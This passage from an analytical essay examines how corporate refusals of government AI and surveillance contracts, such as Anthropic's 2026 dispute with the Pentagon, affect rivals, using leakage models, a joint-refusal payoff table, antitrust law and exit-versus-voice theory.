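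When there is only one buyer, each negotiation also sets an example for the others. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports the view of Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who argued that Anthropic's demands largely matched existing law and that the Pentagon forced the confrontation partly as a show of strength. If the Pentagon had given way to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have asked for the same limits. A police department is one of many buyers, so it can accept one supplier's conditions without worrying that other departments' suppliers will demand them too.

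Other revenue helps a firm survive the loss of a contract. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon contract, whereas a defence start-up with one government customer could not have. But a firm with a lot of other business gives a government more to threaten, as Anthropic found when Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with it.

Visibility and exposure both work through K, and each has little effect without the other. Employees cannot object to a contract they have never heard of, and publishing a contract does a company little harm if its customers approve. Anthropic was highly exposed. Its reputation for safety had helped it recruit leading researchers, and Amodei faced strong internal pressure to stand firm, according to Understanding AI. Signing might have harmed Anthropic more than it would have harmed xAI, even for the same contract.

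### How well do the conditions fit the cases?

In the table, a plus means a condition favoured stricter terms among rivals, a minus means it favoured replacement or looser terms, and a zero means its effect was mixed. The scores are rough judgments, and the total gives every condition the same weight.

| Refusal | Few substitutes | Hard to replace | Many buyers | Other revenue | Visible terms | Exposed rivals | Total | What rivals did |
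|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, censored search in China, 2010 | − | − | − | + | + | − | −2 | Stayed in China |
| Google, Maven, 2018 | − | − | − | + | − | 0 | −3 | Took on the work |
| IBM, facial recognition, 2020 | − | − | + | + | + | + | +2 | Amazon and Microsoft tightened; specialists kept selling |
| Microsoft, Nimbus bid, 2021 | − | − | − | + | − | 0 | −3 | Google and Amazon accepted the terms |
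| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | − | − | − | + | − | 0 | −3 | Announced no change |
| Anthropic, Pentagon, 2026 | − | + | − | + | 0 | + | +1 | OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the clause |

IBM's exit from facial recognition has the highest score and is the only case in which large rivals announced stricter terms. It is also the only case with many buyers, which fits the idea that a single powerful buyer discourages rivals from imitating a refusal. But facial recognition earned these firms very little and they all faced the same protests, so the number of buyers may not explain the stricter terms.

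Every refusing firm in the table had plenty of other revenue, and every buyer had other suppliers, so the table cannot show whether either condition makes a difference. The cases may be this similar partly because of which refusals become public. A firm that cannot afford to refuse usually signs, and a buyer with no alternative may quietly accept the supplier's conditions.

The score of +1 for Anthropic's case implies that rivals should have become somewhat stricter, but all three accepted the clause. One reason is that the effects of the conditions are not simply additive. A single capable supplier with little to lose can set the minimum standard by itself, and a government's ability to damage a firm's other business may outweigh several advantages on the firm's side. The score fits OpenAI's later behaviour better, since the company tightened its surveillance wording after staff and customers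 saw what it had signed.

The model assumes that a rival is free to choose, but Google and Amazon may not have been in the Unit 8200 case. They had already signed the Nimbus terms, which reportedly forbid them to restrict Israel's access, so even very favourable conditions in 2025 might not have changed what they supplied.

The Chinese case fits the idea of a buyer only loosely, because Google's users were the people searching but the government decided which search engines they could use. The Nimbus row is also uncertain, because there is little evidence that Microsoft rejected terms its rivals accepted. The table omits Google's withdrawal from the JEDI cloud contest because Google probably would not have won.

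### Refusing together

Most of these obstacles would shrink if the capable suppliers refused at the same time. The buyer would have no good substitute and would find it much harder to punish them all. *Trade Leakage and the Design of a Carbon Tax* describes a similar effect in climate policy, where a tax on fossil fuels works better if suppliers outside the taxing countries cannot easily expand. Persuading the countries with the most flexible supply to join the tax therefore reduces leakage.

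*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a single polluting employer that hires from a large pool of workers. If enough workers boycott the employer, it will clean up rather than hire from a much smaller pool, and the boycotters lose nothing because they get their jobs anyway. A government buying AI from a few companies is in a similar position to the employer, and its suppliers are in the position of the workers.

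Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argued for joint refusal just before Anthropic's deadline. It said that because only a few leading AI models existed, their makers had leverage if they acted together, and that any company giving in would show every powerful customer that pressure works. xAI had reportedly already signed, so the appeal was effectively to Google and OpenAI.

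Whether a joint refusal would hold depends on K. Suppose three suppliers compete for $600 million of work, which the Pentagon divides equally among those that accept its terms. If all three refuse, the Pentagon gives in and pays each $200 million on stricter terms, with no backlash or punishment. If any supplier accepts, one that refuses gets no work and faces an average punishment of $500 million. The table shows one supplier's result in millions of dollars.

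| What the other two do | If K is 300 | If K is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold out | Refuse: +200; sign: +300 | Refuse: +200; sign: +100 |
| Both sign | Refuse: −500; sign: −100 | Refuse: −500; sign: −300 |

When K is 300, the supplier does better by signing, regardless of what the others do, so only an enforceable agreement would keep the whole group refusing. When K is 500, the supplier does best by copying the others, as in the threshold model. The group can then keep refusing without a binding agreement, but only if each member is confident that nobody else will sign.

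That confidence was missing in February 2026. The Decoder noted that Altman had publicly signalled solidarity with Anthropic only days before he made his own deal. The New York Times, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, reported that the Pentagon already had a framework with OpenAI before Anthropic's deadline passed. Michael therefore knew he had a replacement when he decided against giving Anthropic more time. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* described the industry's leaders as silent.

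Secret contracts make the problem worse. Broccardo and colleagues point out that people who announce a boycott may be tempted to drop it later, and that others will doubt them if nobody can check. They contrast private investors with Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which regularly publishes its holdings. If a supplier published its whole Pentagon contract, much as the fund publishes its holdings, its competitors could see whether it had kept its word.

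A refusal by every firm might still have failed. The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and could have tried the same against others. Schneier on Security argued that the Pentagon had plenty of options even if no big technology company would supply it. A government can also run AI models that anyone may download, which their developers have no practical way to withdraw. The military might then have had to accept a weaker model, but it may be willing to do so to avoid letting suppliers set its rules.

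### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its own customers and terms, but it is much stricter when competitors agree on them. OpenAI reportedly believed that the law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about the Pentagon's offers, and it had some reason to be careful.

In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a joint refusal to work for a government was illegal. A group of lawyers who defended poor people in Washington's criminal courts had agreed in 1983 to take no new cases until the city paid them more, and the city had raised their fees. In an earlier case, the court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court has protected a political boycott by Black residents of a Mississippi town who stopped buying from white merchants, but they were customers seeking equal rights, whereas AI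 companies would be competitors deciding together what to sell.

AI companies could say that, unlike the Washington lawyers, they were not asking for more money. A court might find that important, but it might also see competitors depriving a customer of something it could otherwise have bought.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 could test how far companies may cooperate on safety. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies mainly on the events of 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day urging companies to cooperate on a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him.

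The plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut" and say would give subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, that acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The employees meant this as a reason for government action, but the plaintiffs present it as an early sign of coordination.

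The lawsuit is about the pace of AI development, so a ruling would not directly settle whether companies may jointly refuse a military use. Ordinary subscribers would find it harder to claim harm from a refusal of two military uses, because their products would not change. But if public replies to a competitor's essay can count as evidence of an agreement, then public statements, the simplest way for suppliers to reassure each other, become risky. Each company would have to decide alone and hope that its competitors made the same choice.

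Amodei had suggested that the government grant a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The idea is even less promising for a joint refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because the government would have to let its suppliers unite against it.

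Asking for a law is safer, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may do it. A law could also solve the leakage problem. Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals* explains that leakage disappears when policies cut the supply of a fuel and the demand for it by equal amounts, because the price doesn't rise. Similarly, if Congress barred agencies from a kind of surveillance, they would stop looking for someone to supply it.

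### Is it better to stay and bargain?

Refusing a sale is a form of what Albert Hirschman called exit, while trying to change the customer's behaviour from inside is voice. Broccardo and colleagues compare the two in a model of polluting companies. Suppose a factory causes $100 of harm and could prevent it for $40. If shareholders vote, a majority that cares even slightly about other people will choose to prevent the harm, because each of them owns so little of the company that their share of the $40 is almost nothing.

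A boycott is much harder to sustain, because each participant gives something up and selfish customers buy more of what the boycotters leave. With these numbers, nobody in the model boycotts unless some people weigh others' welfare at least 30% as heavily as their own. A boycott can also succeed when cleaning up would cost more than the harm it prevents, so success does not prove that the boycott was worthwhile.

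These results favour voice, but voice in the model means a binding vote, and Anthropic had no vote on Pentagon policy. Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, found that investors' engagement with American companies generally works, particularly when directors are up for re-election. Managers evidently listen more when their jobs are at stake. Suppliers have no such power over a defence secretary, although voters and Congress have some.

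Exit has advantages that the model leaves out. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that it attracts more publicity, because every well-known person or institution that joins makes news. They cite one study in which 24 of 90 boycotts at least partly achieved their aims, and another that found successful boycotts worked mostly by damaging the target's reputation rather than its sales. Anthropic's refusal likewise did more to draw attention to the purchase of Americans' data than to deprive the Pentagon of AI.

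The strongest argument for staying is that another firm would replace the one that leaves. Scott Rutter, a retired Army officer, applies this replacement argument to Anthropic in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He wants a permanent panel drawn from industry, the military, government and civil society to set the rules, and he wants those rules written into law. They would be more durable than one company's contract, but no such panel existed when Anthropic had to respond.

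The leakage formula allows a rough comparison of leaving and staying. If rivals would replace 94% of what a firm withdraws, leaving prevents 6% of the disputed use, and staying prevents more if the firm can block more than 6% from inside. At 50% leakage, it would have to block more than half. This comparison ignores any influence on rivals. Also, a company that cannot see what happens on a classified network may never know how much it blocks.

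Anthropic tried to stay. Through Palantir's Maven system, it took on some of the work that followed Google's exit while keeping two limits of its own. Those limits lasted until the Pentagon changed its policy and found other suppliers. Even then, Anthropic didn't leave by choice, because the Pentagon made it choose between accepting the clause and being expelled.

OpenAI seems to have gained more by bargaining than Google did, perhaps partly because it negotiated when Anthropic's refusal had left the Pentagon short of suppliers. A company has little bargaining power if it is known to be unwilling to walk away, but if it is willing, it may have to do so.

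Google left the drone-swarm contest without losing its place as a Pentagon supplier, but the Pentagon could carry on with xAI.
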